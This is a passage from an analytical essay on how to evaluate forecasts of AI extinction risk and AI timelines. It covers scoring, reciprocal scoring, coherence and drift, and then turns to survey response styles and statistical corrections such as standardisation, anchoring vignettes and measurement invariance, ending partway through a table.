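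The survey's 5% and the tournament's 3% are answers to different questions. The survey set no deadline, asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, and mentioned extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. The two tournament figures are answers to the same question, and they still differed by a factor of eight after four months in which participants could earn money by persuading each other.

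The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. At least a quarter of the AI experts therefore gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster.

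### Why one outcome cannot settle it

If humanity survives to 2100, the 3% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast will get 0.00001, a difference of less than 0.001. Someone who had found the two forecasts equally credible should then raise their confidence in the superforecasters' forecast only from 50% to 50.7%.

We can't check extinction forecasts against how often extinction happens, because we have only one planet to observe. A hundred independent trials with the same probability would probably be enough to tell the forecasts apart. If the probability were 5%, the event would happen in four or more trials 74% of the time, compared with 2% of the time if it were 1%. For the tournament's figures, the useful threshold is two events, which 100 trials would reach 81% of the time at 3% and 6% of the time at 0.38%.

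Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable", even for forecasters with long records. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so the habit affects only one forecast in a hundred, and it barely worsens the score even then. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would be ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

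Those numbers are so large partly because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events. By the same approximations, about 100,000 questions would then be enough, of which about 1,000 would have a true probability below 1%. Large errors can be detected with fewer questions. If a forecaster gives 1% to events whose real chance is one in a million, 300 independent cases will almost certainly pass without one happening, while a true 1% risk would produce no events in 300 cases only 5% of the time.

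So analysts can detect the habit in fields with hundreds of comparable rare events. With human extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for the simpler reason that there are no past cases to count.

Distant timelines are less of a problem to score than extinction risk, because the date will eventually arrive. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel in what year most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, if they do so before 2100. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Because these forecasts are only three years apart, a single outcome will give almost no evidence about which group forecasts better.

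### Trusting whoever was right before

Because these forecasts cannot yet be scored, researchers have looked for other ways to judge them, such as trusting the people who were most accurate on questions that have already resolved. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

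This result rules out a strong, easily visible link between forecasting skill and risk estimates, but not a moderate one. The groups of participants were almost equally accurate, and a score from 38 questions contains a lot of luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If measured accuracy had a correlation of 0.4 with real skill, a true correlation of −0.5 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only −0.2, and with 169 participants the margin of error is about ±0.15.

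The choice of questions is a deeper problem. The tournament's report noted "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. If both groups expect much the same world in 2030, observing that world will not show which group is right about 2100.

One question that does divide the groups is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to one. Even a yes would concern only the technology's arrival, and someone who correctly predicts that it comes early can still be wrong that it is deadly.

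### Forecasting the other forecasters

The tournament's organisers had anticipated the wait for outcomes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed reciprocal scoring, in which the organiser randomly splits very accurate forecasters into two teams and asks each team to predict the other's median forecast. The teams can find out within days how well they predicted each other's 25-year forecasts.

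The hope is that a team can best predict the forecasts of another careful, well-informed team by working out the true answer, since the other team is trying to do the same. This depends on ground rules that prevent collusion and lazy guessing. The three researchers treat the method as a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as it agrees with real outcomes where those exist. They report a high correlation between the method's results and real outcomes in the short run.

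The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the tournament participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that the people most concerned about AI expected the other participants' long-range AI forecasts to be higher than they were.

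That is a real mistake, but it is about other people's views rather than about AI. Nearly half of the participants were superforecasters, who mostly gave low estimates. People who assume that others think roughly as they do will predict such a group's answers well if their own estimates are low and badly if they are high, whether or not they are right about AI. A fairer test would use a group whose median was far from both camps' views.

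Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method can work for extinction at all. It works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and they think there is too little evidence for effort to help. The tournament's medians are also public now, so participants in a future round could start from those figures and adjust them slightly. Their forecasts would then agree closely, but that would be little evidence that they were accurate.

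### Coherence between answers

Analysts can already check whether forecasts of distant events obey the rules of probability. For instance, a special case can't be more likely than the general case that includes it. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. They asked others for the probability of a special case, that human inability to control AI will cause such an outcome.

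Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so answers to the second question should be lower, unless respondents think losing control is practically the only danger. Yet 51% of the people asked the second question gave a probability above 10%, compared with 47% for the general question. Different people answered the two questions, and the four-point gap could be chance, but there is no sign that answers to the second were lower. The gap of more than sixty years between the dates for HLMI and FAOL looks like a much larger inconsistency of the same kind.

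Checking forecasts for coherence can reveal a bad set, but it can't show which of two coherent sets is more accurate. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% and someone who puts it at 0.38% may both be perfectly coherent.

In the tournament, participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. These answers can be coherent, since the participants may believe that governments handle every danger badly. But the same pattern would appear if some people just write larger numbers than others.

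A related check compares a forecast of an enormous disaster with forecasts of smaller ones. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) recommends this for any estimate that also implies how often smaller, more common disasters happen, because people can compare that frequency with the record. Scientists do this with asteroids, extrapolating from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones that nobody has seen.

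*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project that applies the idea to AI. AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause losses of various sizes, from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to a tenth of the world's population. Their forecasts for the largest loss are below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

Forecasts of smaller losses can be tested within a reasonable time. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance every year to an AI accident that kills a thousand people, her forecast implies only an 11% chance of ten years without one, so a quiet decade would count against her. Smaller losses may be less useful for judging the risk of extinction. A large asteroid obeys the same physics as a small one, but a hospital system that fails and an AI that deliberately seizes power are different kinds of event, and a long record of such failures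 may be little guide to the chance of a takeover.

### Drift

A forecaster's revisions can also show that something is wrong before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose you give HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 and are waiting for the result of an important experiment. You think there is a one-in-three chance that the result will raise your forecast to 60%, and a two-in-three chance that it will lower it to 30%. The weighted average of those two forecasts is 40%, which matches your current forecast. If the average were 50%, you would already have reason to forecast 50%.

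A rational forecaster's probabilities can change a lot, but neither she nor anyone with the same information should be able to predict the direction in advance. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that a forecaster is reacting too slowly to the evidence.

The rule applies to probabilities, but not exactly to dates. If HLMI had the same chance of arriving every year and its 50% date were 24 years away, the 50% date would still be 24 years away after a year without HLMI. It would therefore have moved one year later. Without other news, sensible forecast dates for something that hasn't happened should move gradually later.

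The surveys' combined date for HLMI has moved the opposite way, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the newest wave. It looks as if respondents keep failing to allow for the next surprise, but there have been only three revisions, and if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way one time in four. Most of the change, 13 years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released between them, and that kind of news should move a forecast.

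Forecasts for individual tasks have moved in both directions. Most of the predicted dates moved later after 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier.

The people answering also changed from survey to survey. If newcomers expect faster progress than the people they replace, the combined date will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind. But Grace and colleagues found that authors from the venues added in 2023 had similar opinions to those from the original two. The 49 researchers matched between 2016 and 2019 gave later dates in 2019, though not significantly later.

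LEAP avoids this problem by questioning the same people again. In its first wave, in summer 2025, panellists predicted where AI would rank by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered again in spring 2026, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

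The rise is a real change of opinion, because the same people answered both times. But it is only one revision over nine months, and about a quarter of participants moved by more than one level, 15% up and 11% down. If the average rises again in each of the next few waves, panellists will have good reason to think they are updating too slowly, and should move further at once.

Individual forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that in late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts again. Such reversals are closer to what the rule predicts than steady movement in one direction, even if they can look careless.

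The median chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so it passes the drift test. A number that people repeat out of habit would pass too. The mean, however, fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, while the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

### Learning from feedback

Researchers have found good calibration among weather forecasters and expert bridge players. Both groups make similar judgements repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A bridge player who bids for ten tricks has, in effect, estimated her chance of winning them, and finds out a few minutes later whether she did. After hundreds of such cases, people can learn how sure they should feel when they say "70%" and correct themselves if they have been using it wrongly.

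Nobody gets regular feedback on forecasts of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues compare the field to early climate projection and pandemic modelling, where events are also too rare to provide it. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines that found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had failed. They also warn that someone who is well calibrated on next year's benchmark scores may be badly calibrated on the date of human-level AI.

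The lack of feedback may also change how people argue. In the tournament, the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger and colleagues think this is consistent with people searching more freely for evidence that supports their own side when they are less likely to be embarrassingly proved wrong. That explanation should apply equally to people who give extremely low long-range forecasts, though forecasts near zero are less likely to look extreme.

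Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggested training forecasters in simulated worlds, where they could practise with probabilities below 1%. Forecasters might learn this way to treat 0.1% and 1% as very different numbers, but they couldn't learn which of the two applies to AI.

AI forecasting systems face the same difficulty. According to a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. They can also answer thousands of questions and get quick feedback, which no human can do. But they underestimated AI progress, as the human superforecasters did. In the summer of 2026, both gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in November.

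Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling an AI forecasting system to adopt the view of people who expect rapid progress doesn't help, because the system raises all its estimates about AI without working out what that view implies. The blog says the ideal test of long-range skill would be to remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and ask it to forecast them. This would provide the missing feedback on forecasts that span decades, but not on extinction forecasts, because human extinction has never happened.

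### Should policymakers use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are guesses, though they look like measurements. They say a sceptic could have three reasons to trust a probability. It can be based on how often similar events have happened, as a car insurer's estimates are, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. It can be based on a reliable theory, as with asteroids, but there is no such theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Or it can rest on the personal judgement of a forecaster with a good record, but no relevant record exists.

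They also suspect that the guesses are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may also raise the guesses. A forecaster who can't decide between 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% has a middle value of 0.1%, but the best answer under a proper scoring rule is the average, 3.4%. The average is the right figure for calculating expected losses, so this is not exactly a bias, but it would be wrong to read 3.4% as the forecaster's typical view.

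Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts if they had to choose, on the grounds that trained forecasters have usually beaten specialists. On the tournament questions that have since resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the experts did better on the AI questions, which weakens that argument.

When Narayanan and Kapoor reposted the essay in October 2026, they added a preface that narrows the claim. They object that policymakers may treat these particular numbers like other forecasts, which usually come from a tested method. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. They favour numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

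*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that everyone in this debate is already forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be useful "even if the risk is negligible", and claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. Those statements also imply probabilities, but vaguer ones. People interpret words such as "unlikely" very differently, whereas a number at least shows where two people disagree.

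The reply also defends probabilities for unique events with an example from Ukraine. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave Russia a 34% chance of invading before 2023. They raised this to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while the press published confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example shows that forecasters can do well on an event with no close precedent. But they received new evidence regularly and had an answer within ten weeks, neither of which is true of the disputed question.

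The reply's better argument is that people can learn from how a forecast changes. Suppose one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. If the first moves to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, the first did not expect such an attack and the second did. Forecasting such changes is useful even if neither starting figure deserves any trust, because both people learn what to watch for.

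How much the exact figure matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove the whole risk, and a government compares its cost with the expected loss. The measure is worth up to 0.38% of the loss from extinction by the superforecasters' estimate, and up to 3% by the experts'. Both groups should agree to adopt it if it costs less than 0.38% of that loss and to reject it if it costs more than 3%. They disagree only if the cost is in between.

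That calculation breaks down if the loss has no limit. Some people count all the future lives that extinction would prevent, and then almost any probability above zero justifies almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Anyone who reasons this way would favor the same policy at 3% as at 0.38%, so a better forecast would not change it.

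Sarma and colleagues suggest treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to say how the outlook would change under different policies, since a government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given action would lower it. Such conditional forecasts are hard to get even from the best AI systems. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, about a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones.

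## Response styles: how they are measured and corrected

Response styles are people's habits in using answer scales. Survey researchers have studied them for decades, mostly in ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and some of their corrections rely on assumptions that don't hold for forecasts.

### Counting the habits

*Response Styles in Survey Research*, by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, reviews eight response styles. Most of the research has focused on four of them. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with any statement, and disacquiescence is a tendency to disagree. Extreme responding means favouring the two ends of the scale, and midpoint responding means favouring the middle.

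The simplest measure of each response style is the share of a person's answers that fall on certain points of the scale. On a seven-point scale, acquiescence is the share of answers at 5 or higher, disacquiescence the share at 3 or lower, extreme responding the share at 1 or 7, and midpoint responding the share at 4.

Suppose Fay and Gus hold the same opinions on eight statements, but Fay tends to agree and to choose strong answers, while Gus chooses answers near the middle of the scale.

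| | Answers | Agree | Disagree | Ends | Middle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 7, 7, 7, 5, 5, 5, 3, 1 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 5 |
| Gus | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 2 | 38% | 25% | 0% | 38% | 4 |

If these answers are taken at face value, Fay agrees more, by one point on average and by two points on the first three statements.

The counts can't prove that Fay has a habit, because someone who sincerely agreed with six of the statements would have the same indices. Analysts therefore prefer to count answers to questions on many unrelated subjects, since few people would sincerely agree with all of them. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas recommend about five extra questions per style in an ordinary survey and 10 to 14 in a study of the styles themselves.

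Many surveys have no room for extra questions to measure response styles, so researchers measure them from answers to the questions already there. The two methods can identify different people as having a response style. In one comparison that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe, both methods gave the same overall amount of acquiescence, but the correlation between people's scores on the two measures was low or very low. For extreme responding, the correlation was moderate to strong.

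A plain count also treats every extreme answer as equally strong evidence of an extreme response style, although almost everybody strongly agrees with some statements. In *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008) developed a model that lets questions differ in how much they reveal about response style, and found this necessary for data from 12,506 consumers in 26 countries.

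### What national comparisons have found

Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, analysed how 16- and 17-year-old students in Japan, Taiwan, Canada and the United States answered 57 seven-point questions about school, ability, friends and values.

| | Students | Middle answers | Answers at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 944 | 30% | 23% |
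| Taiwan | 1,357 | 26% | 22% |
| Canada | 687 | 22% | 23% |
| United States | 2,174 | 21% | 26% |

The paper calls these differences small, which is fair for the ends of the scale, where Japanese and American students differ by about 0.2 standard deviations. But they differ by nearly 0.9 standard deviations in their use of the middle, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. The table also suggests that the two habits are partly separate, since Taiwanese students chose the middle more often than Canadians did but chose the ends about as often. The correction depends on whether an analyst models them as one habit or two, according to *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*.

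Chen and colleagues then checked whether response styles had distorted the comparison of country averages. They merged answers 1 to 3 and 5 to 7, which removes any difference between strong and mild answers, and then dropped everyone who had chosen the middle answer. Japanese and American students differed significantly on 47 questions before the correction, on 46 after the first step and on 47 after the second. Between Canada and the United States, the number fell from 27 to 16.

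The corrections mattered little for the East Asian comparisons because the gaps were mostly half a point to a whole point, too large for response styles to produce. Where real differences are small, as between the two North American groups, response styles can account for many of the apparent differences. Merging answers also discards information, so part of the Canadian drop may be due to lost precision.

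Response styles can also create links between opinions, because if some people agree with everything, any two sets of statements will seem related. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, used large representative samples of consumers from 11 European Union countries. When they controlled for response styles, the correlation between caring about health and ethnocentrism fell from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation between caring about health and caring about quality, which makes more sense, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

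The widest of these comparisons, Harzing's 2006 study, covers 26 countries. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (Harzing, 2017) summarises the results. Of the 26 groups, Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the middle most often. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also often chose the middle, but they rarely disagreed. Those in India and Malaysia showed nearly the reverse of the Chinese pattern, and those in Taiwan were in between. Asian countries therefore don't share a single response style, and averaging over them could hide opposite habits.

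*Response Styles In Rating Scales* (Van Herk, Poortinga and Verhallen, 2004) tested whether such patterns reflect real differences of opinion by comparing ratings from six European countries with outside evidence. Greek, Italian and Spanish consumers agreed more and chose the ends of the scale more often than British, French and German ones, and the ratings didn't match national consumer statistics or what people said they did. Researchers can check ratings against this kind of evidence, much as they check forecasts against resolved questions.

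A popular explanation for the differences is that individualist cultures encourage people to state firm opinions and collectivist cultures encourage moderation. Within each country, Chen and colleagues found that students who endorsed individualism used the ends of the scale more (correlations of 0.21 to 0.24) and the middle less (−0.10 to −0.24). But they measured individualism on the same seven-point scale, and most answers were on its individualist side, so a student who tended to choose the ends would usually have scored as more individualist. Comparisons between countries conflict. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite studies in which extreme answers become more common with individualism, less common, or neither.

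The language and format of a survey also affect how people answer. People who answer in a second language agree less, and choose the ends of the scale less and the middle more, than people who answer in their own. An English questionnaire can therefore produce a difference between native speakers and everyone else. Telephone surveys produce more agreement and more extreme answers than written ones. Diamantopoulos, Reynolds and Simintiras (2006), in *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons*, found that even the differences between countries changed with the question format.

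That makes it risky to assume that habits measured on rating scales also apply to percentages, or that the habits of schoolchildren and shoppers also apply to AI researchers. Most studies find stronger response styles among less educated people, so researchers with doctorates may show weaker ones.

### The same habits in percentages

Answering in percentages leaves room for the same habits as choosing labels like "somewhat agree", even though a percentage looks more precise. The closest format that has been studied is the slider, on which people mark any point along a line. Minusa, Matsumura and colleagues (2024) found that some people prefer the ends of a slider, some prefer the centre, and others mark points on both sides of the centre while avoiding the centre itself.

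Four similar habits could affect probability forecasts, and an analyst can count each of them over a broad set of questions:

- **Rounding.** Many people answer in tens. This hardly matters near 50%, where it adds less than 0.001 to the average Brier score. Near zero it matters a great deal, because the tournament's 3% and 0.38% for human extinction both round to 0%. Rounding also makes medians jump. If everyone in a group writes either 10% or 20%, the median moves from one to the other as soon as the share writing 20% passes one half.
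- **Writing 50% for "no idea".** Suppose everyone with an opinion gives an event a 10% chance. If a tenth of one group has no idea and writes 50%, that group's average is 14%. If four tenths of another group do so, its average is 26%.
- **Avoiding or embracing certainty.** Some people never write 0% or 100%, and others write them whenever they feel fairly sure.
- **Giving high or low numbers to everything**, the counterpart of acquiescence. It raises or lowers a group's forecasts for likely and unlikely events alike.

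Comparing answers about likely and unlikely events helps to distinguish a habit of writing 50% when one has no opinion from a preference for high numbers. Writing 50% raises a group's average for unlikely events and lowers it for likely ones, while a preference for high numbers raises both. For example, suppose everyone with an opinion thinks an event is 90% likely and everyone else writes 50%. If 40% of one group and 10% of another write 50%, their averages are 74% and 86%. A survey that asks only about unlikely events can't distinguish the two habits, because both raise the average.

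In the AI surveys, some respondents were given fixed years and wrote probabilities, while others were given fixed probabilities and wrote dates. If a habit with percentages explains a gap between two groups of experts, the gap should be larger among the respondents who wrote probabilities. People also have habits with dates, such as writing "50 years" for the distant future, but there is no obvious reason these would produce the same gap.

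Respondents who think in words such as "very unlikely" also differ in how they turn them into numbers. The best evidence comes from phrases to which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives official numerical meanings. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how the public reads these phrases, using 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. "Very likely" officially means a probability above 90%, but according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, only a small minority read it that way, and most took it to mean around 70%.

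People in different countries also interpret probability words differently. *Lost in translation?* compared the Chinese and British public and found that Chinese interpretations were further from the official meanings and varied more. Two people could therefore both think something is "likely" and write different percentages, though these experiments tested how general readers turn words into numbers, not how researchers who use probabilities at work do so.

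Printing the numbers beside the words helps readers interpret them as the guidelines intend, and for the most extreme phrases it doubled the share who did. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC always print the numbers and let its authors give a narrower range when the evidence allows, such as "Likely (65%–75%)". A survey could similarly show respondents examples of what each percentage means, but the choice of examples would influence their answers, as the list of rare events probably did in the extinction experiment.

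### Standardising each person's answers

The commonest correction uses only the answers themselves. The analyst subtracts a person's average from each answer and divides by that person's standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread:

$$z=\frac{x-\text{person's average}}{\text{person's standard deviation}}$$

Fay's answers have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and Gus's have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. Fay's 7 becomes (7 − 5)/2 = 1, and Gus's 5 becomes (5 − 4)/1 = 1. All eight pairs of answers match after the correction, so the false difference disappears.

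This works because Fay and Gus hold the same opinions. Standardising assumes that everyone's opinions have the same average and the same spread over the whole set of questions, so it also erases real differences in either. If Fay sincerely agreed more than Gus, standardising would give the same result.

Standardising each forecaster's answers makes them useless for measuring calibration. In the earlier example of 20 milestones, forecaster A gave 90% to the likely milestones and 10% to the unlikely ones, B gave 70% and 30%, and D gave 50% and 10%. After standardising, all three have the same forecasts, +1 for the likely milestones and −1 for the unlikely ones, so A's overconfidence and D's pessimism no longer show. Forecaster C gave 50% for everything and has to be excluded, because there is no spread to divide by.

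Published studies can easily overstate what standardising ratings shows. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste—sound correspondences in AI-generated music*, Spanio, Zampini and colleagues (2026) asked 361 people in Argentina, Italy and Japan to rate short pieces of music on scales such as "sweet" and "sour". Ratings differed substantially between countries, but the overall difference was no longer detectable after standardising, and the team concluded that much of the difference came from how people use the scale.

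Standardising would have removed an overall difference whatever its cause, as the team acknowledges. If Argentinians really heard stronger flavours in everything, that difference would have disappeared too. The differences that remained are more informative. Listeners in Italy and Japan mostly called the rough, dissonant pieces sour, while Argentinians called them bitter, and a general habit of giving high or low ratings could not produce that difference.

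Ranking options instead of rating them has similar strengths and weaknesses. In a later study, Harzing and 26 collaborators found that moving from five-point to seven-point scales reduced middle and extreme answers but did little about differences in how readily people agreed, while ranking eliminated all four styles. Everyone who ranks the same items uses the same set of ranks, so nobody can agree with everything. For the same reason, rankings can't show whether one country is more worried than another about everything on the list.

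An analyst can avoid some of this loss by measuring each person's average and spread on the unrelated questions, then using those figures to adjust the answers about AI. The adjusted answers would still show when a researcher expects fast progress everywhere. The method needs extra questions, and it fails if people use the scale differently when the subject or the format changes.

### Wording questions in both directions

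A survey can also balance its statements, so that half favour an opinion and half oppose it. Suppose that, on a scale of 1 to 7, a person's true answers are 5 to "AI will do more good than harm" and 3 to "AI will do more harm than good". If she adds a point to every answer out of politeness, she writes 6 and 4. The analyst reverses the second answer by subtracting it from 8, which gives 4, then averages that with the 6 to get 5, her true answer to the first statement.

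This cancels only a habit of agreeing or disagreeing. If she instead doubles her distance from the middle, she writes 6 and 2. The 2 reverses to 6, so the average is 6.

Balancing also assumes that people read the two statements as opposites. Survey designers often struggle to write such pairs, and translation makes this harder. A respondent may miss a "not", or the reversed statement may make her think of different evidence. Her answers will then seem inconsistent, and the analyst may mistake this for acquiescence. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items: Let's Learn from Cows in the Rain* argues that reversing items is almost never a good way to deal with response bias. According to *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, statistical models of the wording don't solve the problem either.

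Reversed questions are easy to write for probabilities. Researchers can ask for the chance that HLMI arrives by 2050, and later for the chance that it doesn't. The two answers should add up to 100%, so someone who gives 40% and 80% is probably writing high numbers out of habit. But this check can miss people who pull their answers towards the middle, because they might turn 80% and 20% into 60% and 40%, which still add up to 100%.

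### Anchoring vignettes

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed another solution in 2004. Respondents rate themselves and fictional people or situations, called vignettes, on the same scale. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so differences in the vignette ratings should reflect differences in how people use the scale. In the paper's best-known example, Chinese respondents rated their own say in politics higher than Mexican respondents did, and the correction reversed the order.

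Suppose two researchers, Ines and Karl, rate how fast their own fields are progressing, from 1 (very slowly) to 7 (very fast). They also rate two imaginary fields. In the slow field, error rates on standard tests fall by 5% a year, and in the fast one they halve every year.

| | Own field | Slow field | Fast field | Place of own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 5 | 3 | 6 | Between the two |
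| Karl | 4 | 2 | 3 | Above both |

The raw ratings put Ines's field ahead, 5 to 4. To correct them, the analyst keeps only where each person's rating of their own field falls among that person's vignette ratings. There are five possible places: below the slow field, level with it, between the two, level with the fast one, and above both. Ines's 5 is in the third place. Karl gives low ratings, so his 4 is in the fifth, which puts his field ahead.

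Minusa and colleagues name the method's two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people rate themselves and the vignettes by the same standard. If Ines is modest about her own field but not about imaginary ones, the correction will place her field too low. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the vignettes as describing the same thing. Karl might think that test results are weak evidence of real progress. In that case, his 3 for the fast field reflects a different opinion of that field, and the correction mistakes it for a difference in how he uses the scale.

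The method also needs several carefully written descriptions for each subject. In a short AI survey, that would take up much of the questionnaire.

Recalibrating each group on questions with known answers can also correct for response styles in forecasts, and it does not require everyone to understand a description the same way. Researchers have run experiments with such questions in several countries. Applying the results to AI forecasts assumes that people use numbers the same way for quiz questions and for questions about the future of AI.

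### Measurement invariance

The most widely used statistical approach looks for questions that behave differently in different countries. It needs several questions about one attitude, such as trust in scientists, and models each answer as

$$x=\nu+\lambda\eta+\varepsilon$$

Here η is the person's trust, and the loading, λ, is how much the answer rises with each unit of trust. The intercept, ν, is the average answer of people whose trust is at zero on the model's scale, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Measurement invariance holds when people with the same attitude give the same answer, apart from chance, whichever country they are from, so ν and λ must be the same in every country.

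Analysts test this in steps. They first check that the same questions belong together in every country (configural invariance), then require the loadings to be equal across countries (metric invariance), then the intercepts (scalar invariance), and sometimes the variance of ε (strict invariance). Equal loadings are the usual requirement for comparing how trust relates to other things, and equal intercepts for comparing countries' averages. Each added constraint makes the model fit the data a little worse, and the step fails if the fit worsens too much.

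Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, applied these tests to survey answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions to twelve questions about scientists' competence, integrity, benevolence and openness. They measured fit mainly with the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

| Step | Fit | Drop | Largest drop allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
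| Same grouping of questions | 0.956 | | |
| Equal loadings | 0.950 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Equal intercepts | 0.921 | 0.029 | 0.01 |
| Equal variance of ε | 0.870 | 0.051 | 0.01 |

The survey passed the test for loadings but failed the test for intercepts, which matters for ranking countries. Two other measures of fit stayed just within their limits in the intercept test, so the conclusion depends partly on which measure an analyst trusts.

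Passing the test would not have ruled out response styles. If everyone in a country adds half a point to all twelve answers, the differences between questions stay the same, and the extra half point shows up in the model as more trust. The test detects only habits that affect some questions more than others, so it misses uniform acquiescence when every question is worded in the same direction. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite two studies in which correcting for response styles before running such tests substantially changed the results.

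### Aligning countries when the test fails

Many surveys of dozens of countries fail at the intercept step, and analysts then often turn to alignment, which lets each country keep its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses each country's average and spread of trust to make the differences in loadings and intercepts between countries as small as possible overall.

Suppose two countries both have loadings of 1 on three questions about trust. Average answers are 3.5, 3.7 and 3.4 in the first country and 3.8, 4.0 and 4.4 in the second, so the second is ahead by 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0. With a version of alignment that tolerates a few large exceptions, estimated trust is 0.3 higher in the second country, and only the third question appears to work differently there. With a version that minimises squared differences, estimated trust is 0.53 higher, and all three questions appear to work somewhat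 differently.

Either answer could be wrong. Alignment assumes that most questions work the same way in most countries. If only the third question did, the true gap would be 1.0. Yang and Ma chose the squared version because it suits the statistic they used to judge success, and they say it isn't better in every case.

The main analysis used only six of the twelve questions, because alignment worked for benevolence and openness but not for competence or integrity. Some of the integrity results made no sense. In one version with 37 countries, a statistic that should be close to 1 was about −62,000.

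The new ranking of countries had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the original, but 62 of the 68 countries changed places. The median change was three places and the largest was fifteen. A comparison of three ways of scoring the same people shows that most of this movement was unrelated to alignment.

| Comparison | Countries that changed rank | Median change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
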